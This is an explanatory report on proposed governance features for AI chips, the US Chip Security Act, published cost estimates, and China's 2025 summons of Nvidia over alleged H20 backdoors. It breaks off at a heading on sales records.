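# The market and trust costs of governance features in AI chips

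## What chip governance features do and who wants to require them

An AI chip is a processor that performs a very large number of simple multiplications and additions at once. Training and running a large AI model consists mostly of this arithmetic, so developers buy or rent thousands of these chips and link them together in data centres. An ordinary central processor could do the same calculations, but far too slowly to justify the electricity. Most AI chips descend from graphics processing units, which draw the images in video games, and the best-known designer is the American company Nvidia.

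The United States requires companies to get a licence from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security before exporting the strongest AI chips to many parts of the world. Applications carry no presumption of approval, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026). The controls are meant to keep the chips from foreign adversaries, especially China, largely because of military concerns. The public seems to share these concerns. In a Ronald Reagan Institute survey cited in IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026), 64% of respondents wanted chip trade policy to prioritise denying China a military edge, while 24% preferred letting American firms sell abroad. The Trump administration has nevertheless allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to China while Congress has been trying to tighten the rules, according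 to Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026).

A governance feature is hardware, firmware (the low-level software that runs a device) or other software on a chip that lets someone other than the owner verify or restrict where or how the chip is used. An export licence names a place and a user, but the exporter has few ways of knowing where chips end up after they ship. Diversion is the movement of an exported chip to a place or user that the rules forbid, such as when a reseller in a permitted country ships servers on to China. Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025) describes controlled chips still flowing into China under administrations of both parties.

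### From reporting a location to switching a chip off

Location verification is the least intrusive of these features. The chip answers a query, which shows the sender roughly where the chip is and that it was running at that moment. The check reveals nothing else, including what the chip is computing, and doesn't change how the chip computes. But it misses some violations, since a chip can stay in an approved building while a prohibited customer starts using it.

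Attestation reveals more about how the owner uses the chip. The manufacturer builds a secret cryptographic key into the chip. When the chip starts up, it computes a short fingerprint of the firmware and software it has loaded, signs the fingerprint with the key and sends it to an outside party, who compares it with a list of approved versions. Cloud customers already use this technique to check that a host has not tampered with a rented machine. Workload attestation would also report on the computation itself, for example how many chips ran together, for how long, and whether they were training a model or running one. An AI company may regard those facts as trade secrets. Attestation alone does not let anyone stop the chip.

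A chip with an expiring usage licence needs a valid signed permit, which lasts for a few months or a set amount of computation, and it slows down or stops when the permit runs out. The issuer can cause this by not renewing the permit, and needs no connection to the chip at that moment. The owner therefore cannot be sure that equipment it has paid for will work next year. A government could refuse renewal, and a bankrupt issuer or a failed renewal server would have the same effect.

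Remote disabling, or a kill switch, lets an outside party shut down a chip by command at any time, without the owner's consent. An owner might block the command by disconnecting the chip from the network, which would not help against an expiry date. But unlike an expiry date, a kill switch can take effect without notice, and a buyer has to consider what would happen if the command came during a diplomatic dispute or if a hacker learned to send it.

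These features have very different consequences, but customers have difficulty telling them apart in a sealed chip. All of them depend on code or circuitry that the owner cannot freely alter, and a vendor able to install a location check through a firmware update could, in principle, use the same channel to install something harsher. A backdoor, a hidden means of access or control that the owner has not authorised, would be even worse for the buyer. Disclosing a location check does not prove that the chip has no backdoor, so even a fairly harmless feature can make buyers suspect a dangerous one.

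### How timing a reply bounds a chip's position

The usual proposal for location verification relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. A server at a known place sends the chip a fresh random number, the chip signs it with its secret key and returns it, and the server times the exchange. The signature ties the reply to that chip, and because the number is random, nobody can prepare the reply in advance.

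Suppose the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds. Light in a vacuum covers about 300 km per millisecond, so the signal can have travelled 3,000 km at most. It had to go out and come back, which puts the chip no more than 1,500 km from the server. In optical fibre light moves at about two-thirds of that speed, or 200 km per millisecond, and the same reply gives a limit of 1,000 km. In general:

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

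A careful verifier would use the figure for light in a vacuum, because microwave and laser links carry signals at nearly that speed and a smuggler could use one for part of the route.

If the server is in Singapore, a 10-millisecond reply rules out the island of Hainan, the nearest large piece of Chinese territory, on either figure, because Hainan is about 1,950 km away. It also rules out the Chinese mainland, which is farther away. The reply does not show that the chip is in Singapore, because Kuala Lumpur and Jakarta both lie within 1,000 km. Telling these cities apart would take faster replies or more servers in other cities.

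This method errs by making chips look further away than they are, because congested networks, indirect cable routes and slow processing all add time. Every extra millisecond adds 150 km to the vacuum limit. A reply after 20 milliseconds could come from a chip in Hong Kong or from one in Singapore on a bad connection. A fast reply is therefore strong evidence that a chip is close by, but a slow reply is only weak evidence of its location. An owner can make a chip look further away than it is, but can't make it look nearer unless someone extracts the secret key and runs it on a machine beside the server. For honest customers, the practical risk is a false alarm, in which a chip is in the right place but fails to prove it.

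### The Chip Security Act

The main attempt to make verification compulsory is the Chip Security Act. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced it on 8 May 2025, and eight House members from both parties followed a week later. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House select committee on China, said in the committee's *Smuggling Case Shows Urgent Need for Bipartisan Chip Security Act* that the bill aims to prevent American chips "from being smuggled to our adversaries". Cotton's original text, the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025), also aims to prevent theft and other unauthorised use, and suggests that better detection could allow larger and quicker shipments to friendly countries. In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee sent an amended version to the full House, by a vote that The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* records as 42 to 0.

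Some supporters are more concerned about AI itself than about China. In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who disclaims any legal expertise, urges Commerce to act well before the bill's deadlines and to keep records of where exported chips are. Rehman wants these records partly because they could help verify a future AI treaty.

The most detailed recent wording is the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Representative Bill Huizenga offered as an addition to the annual defence bill, in a version dated 28 June 2026. Within a year of enactment, the Secretary of Commerce would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered chip that a company exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country. (The bill as introduced specifically required location verification, within 180 days.) The mechanism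 must allow reliable verification of whether the chip has gone illegally to a destination of concern, meaning any country under a US arms embargo, including China, or any other country the Secretary names. The rules would cover AI chips for data centres and the computers that contain them, but not central processors, network switches, products not meant for data centres, or anything inside the United States.

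Several kinds of mechanism would satisfy the requirement:

- periodic on-site audits or inventories at the approved destination;
- periodic attestations that all the chips are still there, from a company with its headquarters in the US, a subsidiary of one, or another body that the Secretary considers reliable;
- location verification by timed replies to a trusted server, using secure software or firmware;
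- any other method, or combination of methods, that the Secretary finds can show with significant confidence that no illegal diversion has occurred.

"Attestation" in this list means a statement by an organisation that controls the chips, not the cryptographic report described earlier, and an audit means a person counting servers. An exporter could therefore comply with the Act without putting any governance feature on a chip, if Commerce allowed it. The Secretary decides which mechanisms to require and may vary them by region and by company, so the effect on foreign buyers depends heavily on a decision the Secretary has not yet made. Rehman points out a weakness of audits: "periodic" inspections need not be unannounced, which would give a smuggler time to move the evidence.

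The amendment does not mandate a kill switch. Under its rules of construction, nothing in it directs the Secretary of Commerce to require location checks that need physical changes to hardware, or a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism" (geofencing makes a chip stop working outside a permitted area). This is weaker than a ban, and it does not promise foreign customers that Washington will never require a kill switch. The clause limits only what the section orders Commerce to do, and the same rules leave the department's other export-control enforcement powers intact. The Secretary would also have to report on possible enhancements within two years, and could later require them.

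The US government would receive some information. The Secretary could keep a record of the location and current user of every covered chip abroad, and could require companies to report any chip whose mechanism fails to confirm that it has not been diverted. Companies would first have a reasonable time to check or repair the chip, which matters because a slow network could often produce a false alarm.

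The drafters anticipated some commercial harm. The Secretary would assess foreign rivals' chips every year and could waive the requirements, but only after finding that they unduly burden US competitiveness, that they are inconsistent with national security, and that existing export-control powers have not dealt adequately with the volume of foreign chips outside the rules. Congress would get 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative analysis, which would probably need an estimate of lost sales.

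As of early December 2026 the Act is not law. In mid-July Chow relayed reports that senators were set to add it to their version of the defence bill, along with two other export-control measures, the AI Overwatch Act and the Match Act. The House passed its own defence bill by 219 votes to 206 on 22 July, while the Senate remained stalled, according to MeriTalk. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), citing Politico, reports that Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support on 3 December for several chip bills that committee members want in the year-end package. Senator Jim Banks told a defence forum a few days later that export-control legislation from Cotton and others was "baked into" the bill, IANS reported. The defence bill looks likely to pass, since Congress nearly always passes one, but the final negotiations could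 still remove chip provisions or change them, including the Act's June wording.

### Two ways to lose money on suspicion

Market-access cost is the profit a vendor loses, apart from any engineering costs, because a government blocks, delays or discourages purchases of chips that have a governance feature or that it suspects of having one. Suppose a ministry tells its state-owned cloud companies to suspend an order for 10,000 chips, and the vendor expected to make $15,000 on each. The vendor loses $150 million if it cannot sell those chips elsewhere, but it may lose almost nothing if other customers are waiting to buy them.

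Trust cost is the profit a vendor loses when customers act on their own suspicion rather than on a government order. These customers buy less, switch suppliers, or demand discounts and assurances. For example, a cloud company in a friendly country might still buy all 10,000 chips it had planned to, but insist on $1,000 off each and a $2 million outside audit of the firmware at the vendor's expense. This would cost the vendor $12 million even though its unit sales didn't fall.

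The same rumour can produce both a trust cost and a market-access cost, and a careless analyst will count one lost order twice. A workable test is whether the customer would have bought on the same terms if its government had stayed silent. If so, the loss is a market-access cost, even if officials issued only informal advice. The distinction also affects what a vendor can do about the loss. A good audit may well reassure a cloud company, but a ministry that wants to steer orders towards domestic chipmakers can ignore it. Either cost can arise even if the chip does not contain the feature, and China's 2025 case against Nvidia's H20 began with an allegation.

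## What engineering estimates count and what they leave out

The published cost estimates for governance features cover only engineering costs, which include servers, firmware and sometimes chip area. They exclude market-access and trust costs. Based on engineering costs alone, location verification looks very cheap, but the cost of anything stronger is hard to estimate.

### A location check for under $1 million

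In *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), published by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Asher Brass and Onni Aarne estimated that a software scheme that checks a chip's location by timing its replies would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Later writers repeat this figure. Brass and Aarne assumed that the scheme only had to show that a chip was outside restricted countries such as China and Russia, not which city it was in, and that the security modules already inside Nvidia and AMD chips could probably sign the replies after a firmware update, without a chip redesign.

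The main expense would then be the landmarks, the trusted servers that time the replies. Brass and Aarne thought several dozen would be enough for the whole world. South America and Africa are far from any restricted country and would need only a few each, while East Asia and Eastern Europe would need roughly one for every major city or subregion. In a footnote, they give "extremely tentative" estimates that each server would cost $1,500 to $3,000 to set up and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run.

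These prices support the headline figure, but only narrowly. Running a network of 36 landmarks for three years would cost between $270,000 and $810,000, and running 60 landmarks for five years would cost between $690,000 and $2.13 million. Neither range includes programmers' time, because Brass and Aarne gave no separate price for writing the firmware or the servers' software.

The number of landmarks needed also depends on how determined a smuggler the verifier expects. In one of Brass and Aarne's examples, a chip in Tokyo answers a server in Osaka and the signal takes 4.665 milliseconds each way. At the speed of light in fibre, the chip can be no more than 933 km from Osaka, which rules out China. A stricter test assumes the speed of light in a vacuum, which raises the limit to 1,400 km, just far enough to include Shanghai, so a cautious verifier would need a server closer to Tokyo. Based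 on informal experiments, they thought that chips in their declared locations would often fail the stricter test, perhaps more than half the time. They accepted that putting several landmarks in every city of interest would raise the cost significantly, but they did not estimate that increase or the cost of investigating chips that fail.

### From $12.5 million a year to $12.50 a chip

*The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), gives a later and much higher estimate of under $1 million for a firmware update and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for a network of 100 to 500 landmark servers. CSIS doesn't explain where the numbers come from. A Transformer news article, *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, credits them to IAPS and gives a price of roughly $25,000 a year per server,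 which produces exactly the CSIS range, but it doesn't name an IAPS document. The firmware figure may be the 2024 total under a new description, although that total was supposed to pay for the servers as well.

It is also unclear why a server would cost $25,000 a year when Brass and Aarne's highest figure was $6,500. The extra money might pay for staff or better physical security. The larger number of servers is easier to explain. A follow-up design document, also called *Location Verification for AI Chips*, cites research that located machines to within 100 km using 80 landmarks in Europe, and with similar precision using 450 in the United States. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) reports that fewer than 500 landmarks can give good accuracy worldwide. Operators could save money by renting these servers from cloud companies, as the team behind one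 demonstration on Nvidia's H100 chips did, according to Transformer.

The firmware estimate seems plausible. James Petrie, a compute-security specialist who once worked on firmware at Intel, told AI Frontiers that he didn't expect the update to be much work for Nvidia. Nvidia has already developed optional software that estimates a chip's location from network delays, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*, so the company has spent part of the estimated cost.

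If the network costs $12.5 million a year, the top of the range, and checks one million chips, the checks cost $12.50 per chip per year. Fortune (2026) put the price of this kind of hardware at more than $25,000 per GPU in March 2026, so a year of checks would cost at most 0.05% of the purchase price, and four years at most 0.2%. The firmware update would add a one-time cost of about $1 per chip.

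The cost per chip is sensitive to the round figure of one million chips because the network costs about the same however many chips it checks. With only 100,000 chips, the charge would still be only $125 a year, or 0.5% of the price of a chip. With a million chips, a year of checks would cost 1% of the price only if the estimate were too low by a factor of 20, so lost sales could easily matter more than the engineering costs.

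Some of the missing costs are fairly ordinary. CSIS lists export paperwork, audits, incident response plans, and coordination between a vendor's lawyers, engineers and sales staff, but gives no figures for them. Fifty extra employees at $200,000 each would cost $10 million a year, nearly as much as 500 servers. Customers would also have to let the checks through their firewalls, and CSIS points out that some data centres have no outside internet connection, often for security reasons. Those customers would have to weaken their security or arrange another form of proof.

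### Features that need new silicon

Stronger features may need changes to the chip itself, and far fewer figures are available for them. In the broadest survey, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), University of Chester computer scientist Samar Ansari rated 20 mechanisms for monitoring, verification and enforcement on a four-step scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". Ansari rated location checks in software as near-term, and found that meters that count a chip's calculations and off-switches built into the hardware still require research and development.

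Ansari reports a chip-area overhead of less than 1%, based on a design by Petrie that scatters 10,000 small security blocks across a chip. Each block meters usage and enforces an expiring licence by disabling a piece of essential circuitry. A block takes up to 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks need up to 400 million, or about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an H100.

However, Ansari doubts that such small blocks could withstand an attack. An owner with physical access to the chip might work out its secrets by measuring how much power it draws, or disturb the voltage while a block checks its licence. Designers know how to defend against both, but the defences take up area and power, and Ansari thinks 40,000 transistors leave little room for them. The 1% figure is therefore better evidence of the overhead of a working meter than of a secure one.

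Governance features would also take time to develop and deploy. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and that enough of the new chips would come into use only after another four years. According to another assessment in the survey, no working prototype of an on-chip meter exists. CSIS puts the cost of designing a leading AI chip at more than $500 million, rising above $700 million for the newest manufacturing processes. A governance feature would account for only part of that, but even a partial redesign could cost far more than a firmware update.

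Another approach is to seal the chip in a protective enclosure with a second processor that monitors everything going in and out. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes an enclosure that erases the chip's secret keys if somebody tries to break in and can optionally destroy the chip. The paper expects that reaching a very high standard of physical security could take several years, and it gives no price. According to Ansari, nobody has published an estimate of how much the second processor would slow the chip down.

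*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) explains why such an enclosure is difficult to build. The report grew out of an August 2024 workshop of specialists in hardware security, machine learning and policy. Much existing research on tamper protection concerns smart cards and other low-power devices, but an AI chip draws hundreds of watts, and the enclosure has to let the heat out. A sealed enclosure might also stop the owner from repairing a faulty chip.

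Tamper-detecting enclosures can also raise false alarms. If each enclosure wrongly detected a break-in once every ten years, an owner with 10,000 chips would get about 1,000 false alarms a year, or nearly three a day, and each one could interrupt a training run. If the enclosure destroyed the chip every time, the owner would lose a tenth of its chips each year.

O'Gara and colleagues expect extra research, testing and components to make chips more expensive, but suggest that the percentage increase might not be large because leading AI chips already cost so much. This is plausible for a small circuit but harder to judge for a sealed enclosure, which nobody has yet built for an AI chip. As with landmarks, the cost depends heavily on how good the evidence has to be. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* similarly notes that solutions for checking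 location vary greatly with the precision required and with the cost, power and performance needed to ensure a correct answer.

### What each study covers

In the table below, a cost is "counted" if the study gives a number for it, whether in dollars, chip area or years.

| Study | Feature | Costs counted | Costs mentioned without a figure | Costs absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAPS (2024) | Location verification in software | Setting up and running servers; total under $1 million for several years | A denser network of servers | Investigating failed checks; customer distrust; lost sales |
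| CSIS | Location verification | Firmware update; 100 to 500 servers; design of a whole chip | Compliance staff; audits; loss of trust; customers changing supplier | No major category |
| Ansari (2026) | 20 mechanisms | Chip area; years of development and deployment; the IAPS total | Power use; manufacturing complexity; resistance from foreign governments | Lost sales; discounts to wary customers |
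| O'Gara and colleagues (2025) | Location verification, licensing, and checks on workloads and clusters | None | Research; testing; components; repairs; false alarms; privacy fears | Lost sales |
| Petrie and colleagues (2025) | Sealed enclosure with a monitoring processor | None | Years of development; updating the rules; potential for abuse by governments | Lost sales |

Of the five, only CSIS lists departing customers as a cost, but it does not estimate how many might leave or what their business is worth. It also reports that chipmakers worry less about the technical expense than about how the features would look in countries that care about sovereignty.

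Ansari instead includes foreign resistance in the feasibility ratings. Remote disabling is rated as requiring research and development on technical grounds and as speculative on political grounds, because countries that import chips would object to another state being able to disable them. The political rating helps treaty drafters, who need to know whether countries would accept the idea. But a single rating cannot show a vendor that some countries would keep buying, others would demand concessions and a few would leave.

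### When leaving out politics is fair

Engineers have good reasons to leave market reactions out of their estimates. They can rent a server and time a thousand replies, and another team can repeat the measurement, but nobody can run the same experiment on foreign governments. A ministry's reaction depends on diplomacy and on which rival chips it could buy, and it may object for reasons that have little to do with the feature. If an engineer guessed that a vendor would lose 5% of its foreign sales, readers might well trust the guess as much as the measurements beside it.

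Feasibility also comes first, because there would be little point in asking how foreign customers felt about location checks that did not work or that cost $5,000 a chip. A technical study can therefore reasonably leave out political reactions, as long as it states its scope. Ansari does this well, listing the mechanisms' economic costs and the question of who would support or oppose each one among the paper's limitations.

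An engineering estimate misleads when people quote it without saying what it leaves out. A legislator who hears that location verification costs less than $1 million may think this is the full cost of requiring it, but the estimate covers only building and running it. Comparisons between features can mislead in the same way. Judged by chip area, a licensing mechanism that takes up less than 1% of a chip looks almost as harmless as a firmware update. A foreign buyer would probably see a much bigger difference, because the licensing mechanism can stop the equipment from working.

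The narrow scope is also harder to defend when a study mentions commercial benefits. Brass and Aarne suggest that verification could help trade by reducing the need for export bans on whole countries. O'Gara and colleagues say that vendors might gain more customers, and Petrie and colleagues mention new markets. They may be right, but a study that discusses the sales a feature could win should at least mention the sales it could lose. Burga is more balanced in *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*. He favours rewarding vendors who add security features, but warns that requiring immature ones on every exported chip could harm American competitiveness, although he doesn't estimate the harm either.

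Brass and Aarne were also writing in 2024, when they had little foreign reaction to study. Researchers have had at least one case to examine since July 2025, when China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20.

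## China's 2025 summons of Nvidia over the H20

Nvidia designed the H20 for China, limiting its performance to comply with US export limits, and began selling it there in late 2023. The Trump administration blocked those sales in April 2025, so the H20 was off the Chinese market when Senator Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May. After talks in London in June, the US agreed to let shipments resume as part of a deal over Chinese rare-earth minerals, according to Asia Times. The administration lifted the block in July, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced this during a visit to Beijing. Nvidia then ordered another 300,000 H20s, worth about $3.6 billion, from its manufacturer TSMC.

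On 21 July, China's Ministry of State Security warned on social media that foreign chips might contain deliberate backdoors, and suggested that people in sensitive posts could use domestic chips. The same week, the White House published an AI Action Plan that recommended exploring location verification for advanced chips. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) describes both events and translates the later statement by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator.

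The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) summoned Nvidia on 31 July. It said that Nvidia's chips had been "exposed for having serious security issues" and that US lawmakers had called for exported chips to have tracking features. It also said that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's "tracking and location" and "remote shutdown" technologies were already mature. The CAC required Nvidia to explain the risks from "vulnerabilities and backdoors" in the H20s it sold in China and to submit supporting materials, but didn't say what materials would be enough.

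The CAC cited the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law. Each lets officials call in a company when they find a significant risk in its networks, data processing or handling of personal information. Officials can then tell the company to fix the problem or, under the personal information law, order an outside audit.

A summons is closer to a compulsory meeting than to a charge, and Chinese law doesn't normally treat it as a penalty. Chen (2025) points out in *For Nvidia* that a summons can end with no further action, as he says happened to Walmart in March 2025. Geopolitechs put the maximum fine for a company at 500,000 yuan, or about $70,000, which would be trivial for Nvidia.

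A formal cybersecurity review would have been much more dangerous for Nvidia than the summons. If a product fails one, operators of critical infrastructure, mainly government agencies and state-owned companies, can no longer buy it. The American memory-chip maker Micron failed a review in 2023, 51 days after the CAC announced it. The CAC had not opened such a review of Nvidia when it issued the summons.

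### What evidence the CAC had

American lawmakers did want tracking. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a draft rewrite dated 15 July, kept the original bill's location-verification requirement but gave the Commerce Department a year to impose it. However, Tang (2025) reported in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops* that the bill had not moved through Congress by the time of the summons.

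Remote shutdown had less support in Congress. The U.S. Senate bill would have required Commerce to study "methods to modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips, and allowed the department to require such a method later if it judged one appropriate. Representative Bill Foster, a former physicist who co-led the House bill, went further before either version was introduced, proposing rules that would prevent unlicensed chips from booting up (Reuters, *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill*, 2025).

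The CAC did not name the American experts who supposedly considered these technologies mature. The closest public match is probably the same Reuters article. Foster said the technology for tracking chips was readily available and that Nvidia's chips already contained much of it. Independent technical experts agreed. Tim Fist, of the Washington think tank Institute for Progress, told Reuters that the checks would give a general, country-level location. But Reuters reported that blocking unlicensed chips would be more complex than locating them, and Foster was only ready to start asking chipmakers how they might do it. The article supports the CAC's claim about tracking but not its claim about remote shutdown.

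There is no public evidence that the H20 had a backdoor. The CAC's statement contained no code, test results, or examples of anyone tracking an H20 or shutting one down. The CAC didn't explicitly say that a backdoor existed, though asking Nvidia to explain the risks from backdoors "in" the chip suggested it. Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) reported that people had "alleged" security risks. Caixin's *Nvidia Summoned by Beijing Over Security Risks* (2025) went further, reporting that the CAC had asserted that the H20 had a backdoor vulnerability because of its built-in tracking and shutdown technologies.

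The US bill is also poor evidence about chips that Nvidia had already sold. Nvidia had been selling the H20 for well over a year before Cotton introduced the bill, which was still not law at the time of the summons. Wang Xinxi, a Chinese technology columnist quoted by Asia Times, argued that Nvidia could technically have added a tracker anyway, because its chips have private areas where the data is encrypted. This is a fair reason to doubt that an outsider could rule out a backdoor, but it applies to any chip with encrypted storage.

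### How state media used a think-tank report

State media soon cited more detailed sources than the CAC had. On 10 August, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account that The Standard's *Chinese state media says Nvidia H20 chips not safe for China* links to the state broadcaster CCTV, published *How the United States Installs 'Backdoors' in Chips* (2025). The long article relied heavily on Foster's remarks and on a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

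CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) gave Chinese buyers several reasons to worry. It said that AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia already sold chips with many of the features needed for on-chip governance. It proposed a security module that would stop a chip from operating if its firmware was out of date or it lacked a required licence, and suggested that firmware updates could bring early versions of these licences to exported chips. It also suggested rewarding chipmakers for adding such features, for example by relaxing export restrictions on lower-risk customers in China.

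Yuyuan Tantian used this last suggestion to imply that Nvidia might have added governance features to the H20. CNAS had proposed offering market access in exchange for those features, and Washington had just given Nvidia market access. The article gave no evidence of such a deal.

It also omitted CNAS's main qualifications, which were that on-chip governance does not require secret monitoring or insecure "back doors", and that existing features were not yet secure enough to rely on against a determined owner. Some of those features were fairly mundane, such as the one that prevents people from installing unauthorised apps on an iPhone.

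The rest of Yuyuan Tantian's technical argument was hypothetical. A designer could hide a shutdown circuit in the H20's power-management module and set it to trigger after, say, 500 hours of use. Or Nvidia could send a hidden command in an update to CUDA, its software for programming the chips. An expert at the Chinese security company Qianxin told Yuyuan Tantian that a hardware backdoor would be relatively easy but expensive to add during production. Nobody in the article reported finding one in an H20. Two days earlier, an outlet tied to the CAC had published another technical analysis, which also concerned potential risks, according to MLex's *Chinese experts flag data theft, AI security risks tied to Nvidia H20* (2025).

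Feasibility research therefore fed the allegation, at least after the summons. Yuyuan Tantian tried to persuade Chinese buyers that the H20 was unsafe by pointing to existing features, as CNAS had done to persuade American officials that chip governance was practical. It is less clear that the research helped cause the summons. The CAC's statement doesn't mention CNAS, and its reference to American experts fits the Reuters interview with Foster at least as well as it fits CNAS.

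### Nvidia's denial and the advice to buyers

Nvidia denied the allegation the same day, saying its chips have no backdoors that "would give anyone a remote way to access or control them". It repeated the denial in a 5 August essay, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which also opposed adding such features in future.

On 1 August a commentary titled "Nvidia, how can I trust you?" called for "convincing security proofs", according to InnovationAus' *Nvidia must provide 'security proofs' to regain trust*. Many news outlets attributed it to the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's main newspaper, but China Media Project found that the newspaper never printed it. Meng Fanzhe, one of the paper's commentators, wrote it for a WeChat account in a chatty style meant to spread on social media, so it carried less authority than a printed editorial. Nvidia would also have struggled to provide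 the proofs, since an inspection that finds no backdoor can't prove that there isn't one.

Meanwhile, officials pressured Nvidia's customers. The CAC and other agencies met Tencent, ByteDance, Baidu and some smaller companies and asked why they needed Nvidia's chips when they could buy from domestic suppliers, according to Deccan Chronicle's *China Cautions Tech Firms Over Nvidia H20 AI Chip Purchases*. Apart from backdoors, officials also worried that the documents Nvidia collects from customers for US government review could contain sensitive information, according to Harici's *China warns tech giants like Tencent and ByteDance over Nvidia H20 chip*.

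Reports differ on how firm the advice was. Bloomberg's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) describes notices that discouraged companies from using the H20, most strongly for government or national security work. Trivium China's *Beijing pressures firms over Nvidia's H20 chip* (2025) reports that the CAC told more than a dozen technology companies to halt purchases. Most of these accounts rest on unnamed sources, but Tencent confirmed on its 13 August earnings call that the scrutiny was affecting its decisions and said it was waiting for more clarity before buying, according to Trivium China's *Tencent pauses H20 buys amid CAC scrutiny* (2025).

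It is unclear whether the CAC ever began a formal review. *China Reconsiders U.S. AI Processors*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the government was requiring Nvidia's processors to undergo a "security review". The phrase could mean a formal review like Micron's, or it could refer loosely to the questions the CAC had already asked.

In September the pressure spread beyond the H20. On 15 September China's market regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken antitrust law. The finding concerned conditions on Nvidia's purchase of the networking company Mellanox (Chan, 2025, *Nvidia violated antimonopoly laws, China says*), not backdoors. Two days later, Bloomberg's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025) reported that the CAC had told Alibaba and other companies to stop testing another Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D, and to cancel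 their orders. By then the CAC did not appear to have published any finding on whether the H20 had a backdoor, and it is unclear whether it has since.

### Why Beijing may have acted

Beijing had some good reasons to worry about security. Yang and Li reported in *US doubles down on chip tracking as China flags Nvidia 'backdoor' fears* that a senior US official said in August that the administration was pushing to embed tracking in chips. A Xinhua commentary, *America turns chip trade into a surveillance game* (2025), cited reports that US authorities had hidden trackers in some shipments of advanced chips. In one 2024 case, the trackers were reportedly hidden inside Dell servers containing Nvidia chips. Those trackers were not part of the chips, but a buyer who heard about them might reasonably wonder what else was in the equipment.

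Chen, who spoke to sources close to the CAC, reports that they feared the US might one day disable Nvidia's chips remotely. This fear doesn't depend on a backdoor in the H20s already in China, and it fits the stronger warnings about government and national security work, where a sudden shutdown could do the most damage. But it doesn't easily explain why the CAC acted only after the H20 had been on sale for so long, unless the US bill and the AI Action Plan made the danger seem more real.

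Beijing also wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips. Officials, and not only those from security agencies, repeatedly asked buyers why domestic chips wouldn't do. China's industry ministry asked Alibaba and ByteDance to justify their H20 orders (Wu and Olcott, 2025, *China tells Alibaba, ByteDance to justify purchases of Nvidia AI chips*). That question could also reflect security concerns, since switching to a domestic chip would be one way to remove the risk. But security does not explain why Yuyuan Tantian also complained that the H20 was slow and used too much electricity. Beijing later told data-centre operators to buy more than half their chips from Chinese producers, according to Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*.

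American officials had given Beijing another reason to favour domestic suppliers. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the administration had allowed H20 sales so that China would remain "addicted" to US technology, according to Quartz's *China questions Nvidia over fears of security risks with its H20 chip*. But Chinese AI companies had reasons to want Nvidia's chips. DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI developers, had reportedly tried and failed to train a new model on Huawei's chips. Such difficulties may be why some of the advice to buyers stopped short of a ban.

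The evidence for trade bargaining is mostly timing. The CAC summoned Nvidia two days after US and Chinese negotiators finished talks in Sweden, and Bloomberg's *China Targets Nvidia Over 2020 Deal, Straining Trade Talks* (2025) noted that the antitrust finding came during another round in Madrid. Capital Brief's *China state media says Nvidia's H20 chips are unsafe* also cites a Financial Times report that China was seeking looser US controls on a critical component for AI chips. Casting doubt on the H20 could have helped Chinese negotiators argue that access to the chip was not much of a concession. China's commerce ministry had already denied asking the US to lift the ban.

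But the two governments held talks in June, July and September, so almost any action against Nvidia that summer would have fallen close to a round of talks. Chen thought the summons was probably a political signal to a domestic audience and expected H20 sales to remain strong. Reports of official pressure on buyers less than two weeks later make that reading less plausible.

Security concerns and support for domestic chipmakers together explain the episode better than trade bargaining does. The two motives are hard to separate, because a government that fears a foreign kill switch has good reason to build up its own suppliers. Security probably explains why the CAC took the lead and mentioned the US bill. But the questions about domestic alternatives, and the later order to drop a chip that the CAC's July statement had not mentioned, suggest that Beijing would have discouraged H20 purchases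 to some extent even if Congress had never proposed tracking chips.

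## How much of Nvidia's lost China business the allegation explains

Nvidia's H20 sales in China fell from billions of dollars a quarter to almost nothing during 2025, but the fall began well before Chinese officials publicly mentioned backdoors in the chip. The US blocked H20 exports on 9 April, and the CAC did not summon Nvidia until 31 July. The cost of the allegation therefore depends on how many more chips Nvidia would have sold after July without it.

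### The sales record since April 2025

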